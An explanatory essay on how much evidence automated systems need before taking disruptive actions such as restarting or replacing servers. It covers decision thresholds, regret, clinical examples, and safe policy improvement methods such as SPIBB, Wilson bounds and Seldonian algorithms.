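# Minimum evidence before automated systems take disruptive actions, and the use of conservative defaults

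## Why acting and waiting need different standards of proof

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps a situation to an action. It might propose a drug dose based on a patient's blood results, or propose locking a login account based on its activity. Some actions are disruptive because they interrupt a service, are hard to undo, or can do harm themselves. Designers can make the system take a disruptive action only when enough past cases support it, and otherwise do something more conservative.

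When a server in a data centre stops responding, the operator can leave it alone, restart it, or replace it. Some machines recover within minutes if left alone. Restarting clears many faults but cuts off whatever was still running. Replacing the server means moving the customers' work to other hardware, which is the hardest step to reverse. Microsoft has tried out a learned policy for failed servers in its cloud. Restarting and replacing are both disruptive actions. The default action is what the system does when its recommendation is rejected, which here would usually be to leave the machine alone. The support for an action consists of the past cases in which somebody took that action in a comparable situation. Support has to be counted separately for each action, because a company with thousands of records of frozen servers may have almost none in which staff replaced the machine early.

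Leaving the machine alone can also do harm, because a server that never recovers by itself stays down until somebody steps in. So the system needs a way to determine how strong the evidence must be before disruptive action is better than waiting.

### The action threshold

The simplest version has two options, acting and waiting, and one unknown: whether the problem is real. For the server, "real" means that the machine will not recover by itself. Write p for the probability that it is real, B for what acting gains over waiting if it is, and H for what acting loses compared with waiting if it is not. The expected gain from acting is

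p × B − (1 − p) × H

which is positive when

p > H / (H + B).

Suppose that restarting a stuck server saves 18 minutes of outage (B), while restarting one that was about to recover wastes 2 (H). The threshold, H/(B + H), is then 2/20, so the system should restart the server if the probability that it is stuck is above 10%. If replacing the server saves 2 minutes when the fault is real and wastes 18 when it is not, the threshold for replacing it is 90%. If the evidence puts the probability of a real fault at 50%, the system should restart the server but not replace it, because restarting saves 8 minutes on average and replacing wastes 8.

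*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) credits the first derivation of the formula to Pauker and Kassirer, who published it for medical decisions in 1975 and 1980. Elkan derived it again for machine learning in 2001, under the name "cost-sensitive learning". *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit and H is the harm, so only their ratio matters. Doctors already behave roughly this way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

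The formula assumes that acting can change how badly things turn out, but not whether the problem exists. As Dominitz and Manski point out, it does not require an exact probability, only knowledge of which side of the threshold the probability lies on. With a 10% threshold, an estimate of 60% when the truth is 95% still leads to the right action, but an estimate of 8% when the truth is 12% leads to the wrong one.

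### What the default contributes

The default should sometimes be to do more, as an example from surgery shows. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely it is that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. That makes sense if the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary surgery on a benign one. Thresholds among clinicians from different countries ranged from 5% (19 needless operations per needed one) to 40% (three needless for every two needed).

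Van Calster and colleagues define the default decision as the one a doctor would take with no predictive information at all. In their data 434 of 894 women, or 49%, had a malignant tumour. Without a model, then, the best available estimate for any of these women is 49%, which is above every threshold in the clinicians' range. The default is advanced surgery, and the model's use lies in finding women who can safely have less. In a clinic where 2% of tumours were malignant, the same thresholds would make conservative surgery the default. (Real clinics are messier, because case mix and resources vary between hospitals.)

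The results at the 10% threshold show that a good default can supply most of the value. The model put 578 women above the threshold, 414 of them with malignant tumours. Of the 316 below it, 296 had benign tumours and 20 had malignant ones. Van Calster and colleagues calculate net benefit by subtracting one ninth of the false positives from the true positives and dividing by the number of patients. The model scores 0.44, while advanced surgery for everybody scores about 0.43 and conservative surgery for everybody scores zero. Compared with advanced surgery for everybody, the model would miss 20 malignancies but spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation, which this weighting treats as equal to finding about 33 malignancies. The model therefore improves on that default by about 0.01, far less than the 0.43 gained by choosing advanced rather than conservative surgery as the default.

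The data also contained 23% more malignancies than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues found that a cut-off of 6%, not 10%, would have done the least harm at the same nine-to-one stakes, and they note that errors in the model's probabilities tend to shift this figure. Such errors can even make using a model worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. The threshold formula holds for the true probability, which a learned policy can only estimate.

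### When the probability is itself an estimate

Regret is one way to measure the damage from a bad estimate. For a choice between two actions, it is the chance that a rule picks the worse action, across all the samples it might have been based on, multiplied by the loss when it does. Maximum regret is the highest regret across every true probability of a problem that the decision-maker considers possible. The figures below use a scale on which waiting is worth 1 if there is no problem and 0 if there is. Acting is worth a fixed amount in between, which is 0.9 if the threshold for acting is 10% and 0.1 if it is 90%.

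Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, calculated what happens when a decision-maker relies on a single past case, estimating the probability of illness as 100% if that case was ill and 0% if it was not. With a 50% threshold, this works surprisingly well. Its maximum regret is 1/16, compared with 1/2 for ignoring the data and always making the same choice.

With lopsided stakes the result reverses. At a 10% threshold, the maximum regret is 0.10 for always acting and about 0.20 for following the single case. The higher regret occurs when the true probability is 55%. There is then a 45% chance that the single case comes up healthy and the decision-maker waits, which is worse than acting by 0.45. Following the single case also doubles the maximum regret at a 90% threshold, where the better fixed choice is to wait. By Manski's formula, a fixed choice has a lower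 maximum regret than following the single case at any threshold below about 17% or above about 83%. Disruptive actions with large potential harm have thresholds in the upper range, which is a direct argument for making the system ignore very thin evidence and keep to its default.

Applying different standards of proof doesn't require hundreds of past cases. Dominitz and Manski simulated four groups of equal size, each with ten past cases and its own threshold (90%, 70%, 30% or 10%). The best fixed choices made without data had a maximum regret of 0.20. Estimating each group's probability from its ten cases and applying its threshold reduced the maximum regret to 0.04.

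The wrong model spoiled the result. A single average for all four groups, a straight line fitted across them and a logistic curve (the standard S-shaped model for probabilities) each had a maximum regret of 0.20 with the correct thresholds, no better than having no data. Applying one common threshold to all the groups raised their maximum regret to between 0.32 and 0.40. A larger sample would not have solved the problem, because even with unlimited data and the correct thresholds their maximum regret was 0.20 to 0.23. A policy can therefore have plenty of cases in total and still be wrong about the current situation if it relies on cases from situations that do not resemble it.

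These numbers assume a harsh worst case, in which risk can rise and fall between neighbouring groups in any pattern. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next, the logistic curve's maximum regret dropped to 0.03 and the straight line's to 0.08. Evidence from one group can inform decisions about another if the assumption linking them is sound. Manski gives an example of emergency patients with a bleeding disorder, where the chance of a critical bleed differs by at most ten percentage points between women and men. With five past cases of women and fifteen of men, deciding for a woman on the women's cases alone has a maximum regret of 0.065. Counting all twenty cases equally lowers it to 0.051, and giving the men's cases a much lower weight lowers it to 0.034. For a learned policy, "comparable" in the definition of support is therefore a matter of degree.

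An option is not more likely to be right because it is the default. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticizes the usual significance test in medicine for favoring the existing treatment in this way. The convention limits the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment to 5% but allows a 10–20% chance of wrongly keeping the old one, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do. In his example, an early COVID-19 trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir, 19 of 99 patients on the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 on standard care. The investigators reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski argues that putting the burden of proof on the new treatment makes sense when the old one has a good record, and in early 2020 no treatment for the disease had one. He does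 not claim that the trial proved the drugs worked.

Weighing the losses can also reduce the evidence needed. A trial of lymph-node surgery for melanoma enrolled 1,939 patients, a number its investigators chose by conventional rules. They regarded a five-point difference in survival as meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it. Manski multiplies these two figures to get a tolerable regret of 0.0085. He and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough for that level of regret, with a stated allowance for the surgery's main side effect.

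So only a large H, or good evidence that the default works, can justify a higher standard of proof for acting. If waiting is the more harmful mistake, a system that requires more evidence for restarting than for waiting is guarding against the less harmful one.

### Three questions about one server

In a hypothetical case, a learned policy must handle an unresponsive server and predicts how long the outage would last under each action.

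| Action | Predicted outage | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 minutes | 400 |
| Restart | 11 minutes | 60 |
| Replace | 10 minutes | 4 |

The predictions already average over servers that would have recovered and servers that would not, so the policy can compare predicted minutes directly instead of computing a threshold. If it picks the action with the fewest predicted minutes, it replaces the server.

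If each prediction is a plain average of past outages, a single case can change it substantially when there are few cases. Had one of the four replacements run 20 minutes longer, the prediction for replacing would rise from 10 minutes to 15, which is worse than waiting. Adding the same 20 minutes to one restart would raise the prediction for restarting only from 11 minutes to about 11.3. Rules that require a minimum number of past cases are meant to address this problem, but they don't prevent confounding, in which the circumstances that led to an action also affect its outcome. For example, if staff replaced only machines with obvious, quickly diagnosed faults, 10 minutes is too optimistic for an ordinary server, however many such cases accumulate.

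Sixty cases may give a precise enough estimate if restarts all take about the same time, but be too few if most take 3 minutes and a handful take hours. Clinical models have the same problem on a larger scale. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* examines a model of acute kidney injury with a 10% risk threshold for closer monitoring. With data from 20,413 patients, the average chance of placing a patient on the wrong side of the threshold was 2.2%, although it reached 50% for patients very near the threshold. With 511 patients, the minimum that a conventional calculation recommends, the uncertainty intervals around individual risks averaged 17 percentage points wide.

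Whether an estimate is precise enough to act on depends on where its interval lies relative to the decision threshold, as well as on the interval's width. The companion paper on time-to-event outcomes, also titled *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, uses the example of the 10% risk of cardiovascular disease at which doctors typically consider statins. An interval from 30% to 95% may be harmless despite its width, because every value in it supports the same prescription. An interval from 5% to 30% is much narrower but leaves the decision open, because it includes 10%. For the server, the corresponding test is whether the plausible range for restarting stays below the plausible range for waiting.

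Even with perfect predictions, someone would have to decide whether an action's advantage justifies the disruption. Suppose the predicted times are 10 minutes for replacing a machine, 11 for restarting it and 14 for waiting. If these times count only outage, they leave out the labour of moving customers' work and the risk of losing data, and the one minute saved by replacing rather than restarting may not justify either. Restarting saves three minutes over waiting, which may or may not be worth cutting off a process that was about to finish. Some systems choose the milder action whenever the predictions are close. More data would narrow the uncertainty about the three minutes, but somebody would still have to decide what a lost process is worth.

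## Requiring a minimum number of past cases

One way to protect against thin evidence is to set an evidence floor, the minimum number of past cases an action needs before the system may take it. The system sorts situations into groups, such as "server unresponsive, no hardware alarm", and counts how often each action appears in the records for each group. Within a group, it blocks every action whose count is below the floor, then picks the remaining action with the best predicted result.

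With a minimum of 20 past cases, the system restarts the unresponsive server. Replacement is ruled out because it has only 4 cases on record, while restarting has 60 and a shorter predicted outage than waiting. A minimum of 3 would also allow replacement, and a minimum of 100 would allow only waiting. The default action has to be exempt from the minimum, or the system would have no permitted action for a new kind of fault with no records.

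### A waiting period before removing access

Google Cloud measures its minimum in days. Its customers give employees and programs "roles", which are bundles of permissions, and many of those permissions go unused. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares the permissions in a role with the ones its holder has used recently, then recommends removing the role or replacing it with one with fewer permissions. Removing a role improves security if the holder no longer needs it, but otherwise disrupts their work.

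By default, the tool makes no recommendation until it has 90 days of usage data. Administrators can shorten this to 60 or 30 days for a project, as described in Google Cloud's *Configure role recommendation generation*. Google Cloud warns that the earlier recommendations might be less accurate, but does not say by how much. The tool never applies a recommendation by itself, so the role stays the same until a person has reviewed the recommendation.

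Ninety days without use is weaker evidence that a permission is unnecessary when the permission is used only rarely. An accountant who closes the books once a year may go months without using a permission and still need it, but the tool considers at most the last 90 days of use. Google Cloud partly compensates with a machine-learning model that learns which permissions people tend to use together. The model can flag an unused permission in a role as one to keep if the role's holder will probably use it.

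### Copying the baseline where cases are rare

Many systems make a sequence of decisions, in which each action changes the situation for the next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that handles such sequences. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) developed a count rule for it, called SPIBB. The method learns from records of a baseline policy, the existing way of deciding, and cannot test actions in the real environment while it learns.

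SPIBB counts state-action pairs. A state is the situation at one step, so restarting an unresponsive server is one pair and restarting a server that has just rebooted is another. The method works as follows:

1. Put every pair with fewer cases than the floor into a "bootstrapped set".
2. Use the records to estimate how often each action led from each state to each possible next state, and what reward it earned.
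3. In each state, give every action in the bootstrapped set exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. Give all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the best predicted long-run result.
5. Recalculate the predictions for the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose staff handled all 464 server cases in the example, waiting in 86% of them, restarting in 13% and replacing in 1%. With a floor of 20, SPIBB keeps replacement at 1% and restarts in the other 99% of cases. The simple floor would have cut replacement to zero. Nobody knows how good replacement is, but keeping it at the staff's rate in that state means that errors in its estimated value largely cancel when the two policies are compared.

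Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that treats the baseline's probability as a cap. If one slow replacement made replacing look worse than waiting, the capped variant would stop replacing altogether, while the exact-copy version would still replace 1% of the time. The theoretical guarantee covers only the exact-copy version, because the capped variant can abandon an action after a few bad outcomes.

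A hard floor also creates a cliff. With a floor of 20, an action with 19 cases has to stay at the baseline's rate, while an action with 20 can take all the available probability. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cliff with an error budget for each state. Changing an action's probability costs the size of the change multiplied by an error bound for that action, and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The costs in any one state may not add up to more than the budget:

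sum over actions of (error bound × change in probability) ≤ budget

For the server, moving one percentage point of probability from waiting to replacing uses about three times as much budget as moving it from waiting to restarting. Nadjahi and colleagues' faster algorithm takes probability from the worst action and gives it to the one with the largest predicted gain per unit of error. It would therefore favour restarting over replacing at first, even though replacing has the shorter predicted outage.

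This soft version can make small changes on modest evidence, but its guarantee is weaker. When a policy is improved only once, the proof limits the possible loss in proportion to the budget. With repeated rounds, the proof also needs an assumption about how the error in one state relates to the errors in the states that follow. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues note in *More for Less* (2023) that this assumption rarely holds.

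### Results on simulated tasks

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid, where an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise carries the agent sideways or backwards. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated random records, trained a policy with each method and measured each policy's true performance, repeating this 100,000 times. They reported average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%.

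Ordinary reinforcement learning with no minimum number of past cases beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records. A lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent, and the learned policy would then rely on it. The capped variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The exact-copy version did slightly worse, and with a low minimum and only ten trajectories (runs from start to finish) it fell slightly below the baseline.

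Another method in the comparison subtracted a penalty from the predicted reward of rarely seen actions instead of requiring a minimum number of past cases. It performed as well as SPIBB on average, but it too had catastrophic runs on small datasets. It was also very sensitive to the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.003 worked well, but 0.002 was like having no penalty, and 0.004 made the agent ignore the goal and stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful.

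The capped variant's lead depended on which agent had collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues replaced the baseline's records with those of an agent moving at random, the exact-copy version did slightly better. They argue that a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, which helps the capped variant, and that random records lack this bias. Neither version was completely safe when the floor was 10 or less and there were 20 or fewer trajectories.

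A floor helps most when the baseline is already good. Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems with 50 states and four actions, and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, the methods without a floor did better on average and in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious until the datasets grew. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way, only the SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1% of runs, by a standard that tolerates some loss. In a similar test with a strong baseline, Nadjahi and colleagues found that the soft version did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst runs.

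### How many cases the guarantee requires

SPIBB's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy will do no worse than the baseline minus a tolerated loss ζ, where

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √[(2 / N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − G

Here N is the floor, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The discount γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later, and V is the largest size, positive or negative, that the total discounted reward can reach. G is the improvement over the baseline that the estimated model predicts. Nobody knows G before running the method, so Wienhöft and colleagues set it to zero and solve for the floor:

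N = 32V² / [ζ² × (1 − γ)²] × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

A very small problem might have 10 states, 2 actions, a discount of 0.9, a maximum value of 1, a failure rate of 5% and a tolerated loss of 0.5. The number inside the logarithm is then 2 × 10 × 2 × 1,024 / 0.05 = 819,200, and its natural logarithm is about 13.616. The factor in front is 32 / (0.25 × 0.01) = 12,800. Multiplying this factor by the logarithm gives about 174,000 cases for each state-action pair. SPIBB could change every action in every state only if all 20 pairs had that many cases, or about 3.5 million altogether.

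A discount of 0.9 corresponds to planning about ten steps ahead, and the formula squares this horizon, which multiplies the required number of cases by 100. Halving the tolerated loss to 0.25 would quadruple the requirement to about 697,000, but cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.5% would add only about 17%. If the predicted improvement, G, were 0.3, the requirement would fall to about 68,000.

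Without the fallback to the baseline, the corresponding formula has an 8 instead of the 32, which gives about 43,600 cases per pair. But then every pair has to reach that number, including those with actions that the baseline almost never takes. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that even on very small tasks the rarest pair almost always has no cases. SPIBB requires more cases per pair, but only where it departs from the baseline.

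The minimums used in the experiments are far lower. Laroche and colleagues used 20 on the grid and 10 on the random problems, and Simão and colleagues used 7 on similar random problems. With a minimum of 20 in the ten-state problem, the error term is about 47. Total reward ranges from −1 to 1, so no policy could lose more than 2, and the guarantee rules out nothing. The support for minimums this small therefore comes from the simulations.

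Wienhöft and colleagues lowered the requirement without changing the algorithm. Most of the requirement's size comes from the 2^S in the formula, which allows for an action that could lead to any of the S states. They showed that one step with many possible outcomes is equivalent to a chain of yes-or-no steps, in which the server either moves to state 1 or doesn't, then, if it doesn't, either moves to state 2 or doesn't, and so on. The logarithm then becomes ln(8 × S² × A² / δ), so the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of roughly in proportion to the number of states.

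For the ten-state problem, this reduces the count from about 174,000 to 142,000. Wienhöft and colleagues also derived a tighter bound from the exact probability distribution for yes-or-no outcomes, which lowers the count to roughly 94,000. The reduction grows with the number of states. In their example with four actions, a discount of 0.95 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million cases per pair at 100 states, and the yes-or-no version requires about 21 million. They describe the reduction at around a hundred states as a factor of 10, but their formulas give 4.8. They call even the reduced counts infeasible in practice.

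The new bounds can still help people who set the floor by hand. Wienhöft and colleagues started with a hand-picked floor, calculated the loss the old formula would guarantee for it, then found the smaller floor that gives the same guarantee under the new bounds. On the grid task, the policy with the smallest floor began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. They found similar gains on two other tasks, one with 376 states.

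### Continuous situations and unknown baselines

Counting past cases works when the same situation occurs repeatedly. A helicopter's position and speed never repeat exactly, so every combination of state and action would have a count of one or zero. Laroche and colleagues therefore used a pseudo-count in a simulated helicopter task. A past case with the same action counts as 1 if its state was identical, and counts for less the further away its state was, reaching 0 at a cut-off distance. Three cases at 20%, 50% and 140% of the cut-off add 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 1.3. Three very close cases or thirty distant ones could meet a minimum of 3 on this scale, and someone has to define "close".

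Another practical difficulty is that SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities. A company can look them up if the baseline is software, but a hospital usually has only records of what doctors did. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from such records. In a problem with a limited number of states, their estimate is the share of cases in which each action was chosen, like the 86%, 13% and 1% for the server. For the helicopter, they trained a neural network to predict the baseline's action, and also tried shares calculated from pseudo-counts.

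Each method was trained on 1,000 simulated datasets of each size. The helicopter earns up to 10 points for leaving the area near the target corner and loses 1 point for going too fast. The baseline averaged 2.27.

| Method | Average score, 3,000 steps of data | Runs better than baseline | Average score, 10,000 steps of data | Runs better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor (Double-DQN) | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |
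| Penalty for rare actions | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by network | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft version, known baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft version, baseline estimated by network | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

Double-DQN is a standard method that uses a neural network to predict long-run reward. SPIBB uses the same kind of network here, so the difference in their results is large for such a small change to the rule. Estimating the baseline reduced SPIBB's performance only a little with 10,000 steps of data but a lot with 3,000, where it beat the true baseline in only 58% of runs. The network's imitation of the baseline scored only 1.47 on average in the smaller datasets, so SPIBB was falling back on a policy clearly worse than the true baseline.

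The minimum was a pseudo-count of 3 for the larger datasets and 1 for the smaller ones. Simão and colleagues built on settings from earlier experiments and tried several values. A simulator makes this easy because it shows how each policy actually performs. A hospital with only its records could not tune the minimum this way. The proofs also don't extend to neural networks, and Simão and colleagues say the main limitation of SPIBB methods is the lack of a reliable way to calculate a model's uncertainty.

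### What a count leaves out

Sixty restarts that all happened during one power failure provide less evidence than sixty restarts from separate incidents. Simão and colleagues' guarantee for an estimated baseline accounts for this problem by adding an error term that depends on the number of trajectories, regardless of how many steps each one contains, because later steps in a trajectory depend on earlier ones. In the ten-state problem, with rewards of at most 0.1 per step, keeping this term below 0.5 takes about 576 independent trajectories (and raises the total failure rate from 5% to 15%), so a million steps from ten trajectories would not be enough. For servers, it might be more accurate to count all restarts from the same incident as a single case.

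How the designers group situations matters just as much. If they split the 60 restarts evenly across ten hardware models, each group has six, and a floor of 20 blocks restarts on every model. Merging groups raises the counts but can mix dissimilar situations, which ruined the single average in Dominitz and Manski's simulations. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, merge only the counts of pairs that the designers know to follow the same probabilities. For example, if the same component fails at the same rate in several configurations, the cases from all of them count together towards the floor. The guarantee still holds if the designers are right that the probabilities match.

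Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. They calculate each action's best and worst possible results, whatever the probabilities turn out to be. If one action's best result is worse than another's worst result, no optimal policy would use the first action, so nobody has to collect cases of it. Together, these techniques made SPIBB more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude in their tests. They still depend on sensibly defined states. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that standard methods of this kind take the states as given and don't learn how to represent a situation.

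Confounding is a more serious problem, because raising the minimum cannot remove it. Suppose again that staff replace only machines with obvious faults, that replacement takes 10 minutes for those and 30 for the rest, and that half of all faults are obvious. Replacing every unresponsive server would then take 20 minutes on average, which is worse than waiting. With four cases on record, a minimum of 20 happens to prevent this mistake by blocking replacement. Once staff have replaced 16 more machines, the minimum no longer blocks it. With 4,000 such cases, the estimate would be very precise but still about 10 minutes, half the true average.

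SPIBB has the same weakness, since its proof assumes that what happens next depends only on the recorded state and the action. Its fallback only partly avoids the problem, because copying the staff's 1% replacement rate reproduces how often they replaced a server but not which servers they chose. The clue they relied on is missing from the records. Adding it to the definition of the state would fix this, but would split the groups further and leave fewer cases in each.

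### When the fallback is not safe

SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy with the baseline, so if the baseline regularly causes harm, a policy that matches it will too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a separate safety check called a shield. Designers list the states the system must avoid and the ones it should reach, and set a minimum probability of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one.

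The shield then calculates a range for the probability of each outcome of an action, based on the number of cases. At a failure rate of 0.1% per range, 400 cases give a margin of about 10 percentage points in either direction, 60 cases give 25, and 4 cases give 97, which is almost no information. The shield assumes the worst values within these ranges and the safest possible choices afterwards, and blocks every action that falls short of the required probability. SPIBB then chooses among the remaining actions.

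In tests on four simulated tasks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce. To use it, designers must know which states are unsafe and which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely those outcomes are.

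## Requiring a confidence bound on harm or benefit

A count of past cases doesn't show how those cases turned out. In the server example, 60 restarts averaged 11 minutes of outage. If half of them took 9 minutes and half took 13, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from 10.5 to 11.5 minutes. (The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases.) If 56 took 3 minutes and four took 123, the average is still 11, but the range runs from 3.4 to 18.6. Both sets of records pass any evidence floor of 60 or less. Waiting averages 14 minutes, which is above the first range but inside the second, so the first set supports restarting and the second is inconclusive.

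A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on an unknown quantity, computed so that it is wrong no more often than a stated rate. Designers can use it to judge an action by how much harm it could still cause, rather than by the number of cases observed.

### When no harm has happened yet

Suppose staff have replaced four servers and none of the replacements lost customer data. If each replacement loses data with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean replacements in a row is (1 − p)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

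(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four replacements this gives 53%. For 60 restarts without harm it gives 4.9%. Taking logarithms of both sides produces a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

The shortcut gives 5% for 60 cases, which is close to the exact bound, but 75% for four cases, which is too high because p is no longer small. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean cases, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

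Four server replacements without data loss are too few to rule out a harm rate of one in two. They are also consistent with replacement never losing data, so the bound doesn't mean that replacing a server is dangerous.

If the designers tolerate a harm rate of 5%, the system needs 59 restarts without harm before it may restart servers by itself. If one restart has caused harm, it needs 93 restarts in total, and if two have, it needs 124. The bound therefore works like an evidence floor that rises when a restart causes harm. A fixed floor of 60 would be met by 60 restarts whether none or one of them caused harm, although one harmful restart raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

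### A rule for leaving the default

The textbook interval for a rate, the observed share plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, breaks down when the observed share is zero. The standard error is then also zero, so four clean replacements would "prove" that replacing is harmless. Wilson's bound avoids this by calculating the standard error from the hypothetical true rate instead of the observed one. With no harm in n cases it simplifies to

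upper bound = z² / (n + z²)

where z is the number of standard errors allowed, 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. That gives 4.3% for 60 clean restarts and 40% for four clean replacements. Both are below the exact figures, and with four cases the gap matters. If the true harm rate were 41%, four clean replacements would still happen 12% of the time, so the bound would fail more often than the promised 5%.

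Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialBrain*, combine a Wilson bound with a minimum count. Their system is an AI agent that answers questions about sets of photographs, such as which way the camera turned between two shots. It can answer directly or run tools that reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, and it learns from earlier tasks which approach to use. A bad choice wastes computing time and may spoil an answer, so the stakes are low, but the same rule could govern a server. The agent leaves its default only if an alternative meets four conditions:

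1. Both the alternative and the default have at least a minimum number of past cases in the same kind of task.
2. Every one of those cases has a complete cost record.
3. The Wilson upper bound on the alternative's rate of process violations (faulty or unverified steps) is within a tolerance.
4. The alternative's upper cost is at most (1 − δ) times the default's lower cost, where δ is the fraction it has to save.

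The cost bounds are the average cost plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If several alternatives qualify, the agent takes the one with the lowest upper bound. It looks first at records from the specific kind of task, then at records from a broader family of tasks. Well-supported evidence of risk in the specific kind can block a recommendation based on the broader family.

For the server, suppose the average for waiting has a standard error of half a minute, which puts its lower bound at 13 minutes. If restarting must save at least 10%, its upper bound can be at most 11.7 minutes. The steady restarts pass, with an upper bound of 11.5 minutes, and the erratic ones fail, with 18.6. Requiring a 20% saving would lower the limit to 10.4 minutes and block the steady restarts too, although their average of 11 minutes is 21% less than the 14-minute average for waiting.

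Comparing one option's upper bound with another's lower bound is stricter than testing the difference between them. When both averages have the same standard error, the intervals separate only if the averages differ by 3.9 standard errors, while a test of the difference at the same confidence level requires about 2.8. The required saving is added to that difference.

Condition 1 also requires enough cases for the default, so the agent can't abandon a default that it has rarely used in that kind of task, however well the alternative has done.

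None of the conditions checks whether the answers were right, and the agent never sees the correct answers while it learns, so an economical, tidy approach could pass even if its answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave the minimum count, the tolerance and the required saving as symbols without values.

The paper reports no test that removes only the rule. The nearest comparison uses MMSI, a set of 1,000 multi-image questions. The agent scored 57.1%, a control version with a fixed policy scored 57.4%, and the underlying language model answering directly scored 53.8%. So learning when to leave the default didn't improve accuracy, and it didn't reliably save computation either. Of the 480 questions that both the agent and the control answered correctly and that have full records, the agent processed less text than the control on 221. Even this comparison is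 loose, because not every run in the paper used the rule. A later version, apparently the one with the rule, scored 45.7% on MMSI, lower than direct answering, and 75.9% on another benchmark where direct answering scored 67.2%. That version also differed in other ways.

### "No solution found"

Bounds can also cover a whole policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method for this. The method splits past records in two and uses one part to find a promising candidate policy. It uses the other part to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is above the user's required performance, typically the baseline's, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline stays in place.

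The records come from the baseline, so the method has to reweight them to estimate how the candidate would have done. Each record's weight is the probability that the candidate would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the baseline took it. In the example, staff restarted 13% of the servers. For a candidate that always restarts, every restart gets a weight of 1/0.13, or about 7.7, and every other record gets zero. The bound then depends on at most 60 of the 464 records, which makes it wider. In a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. Ten restarts in a row would get a weight of about 725 million, so one such record could outweigh all the others. Long sequences also weaken SPIBB's guarantee, but they can make this kind of bound useless with any realistic amount of data.

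Thomas and colleagues extended the approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes down a measure g of unwanted behaviour, scaled so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and a permitted failure rate δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

probability that g(returned policy) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ

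For the server, g could be the increase in data loss compared with the staff's practice. The probability covers all the datasets the algorithm might have received, so the guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy.

A Seldonian algorithm can return "No solution found", which counts as acceptable by definition. An algorithm that always returned it would meet the guarantee but never improve anything, so a Seldonian algorithm must also be tested on how often it finds a useful policy.

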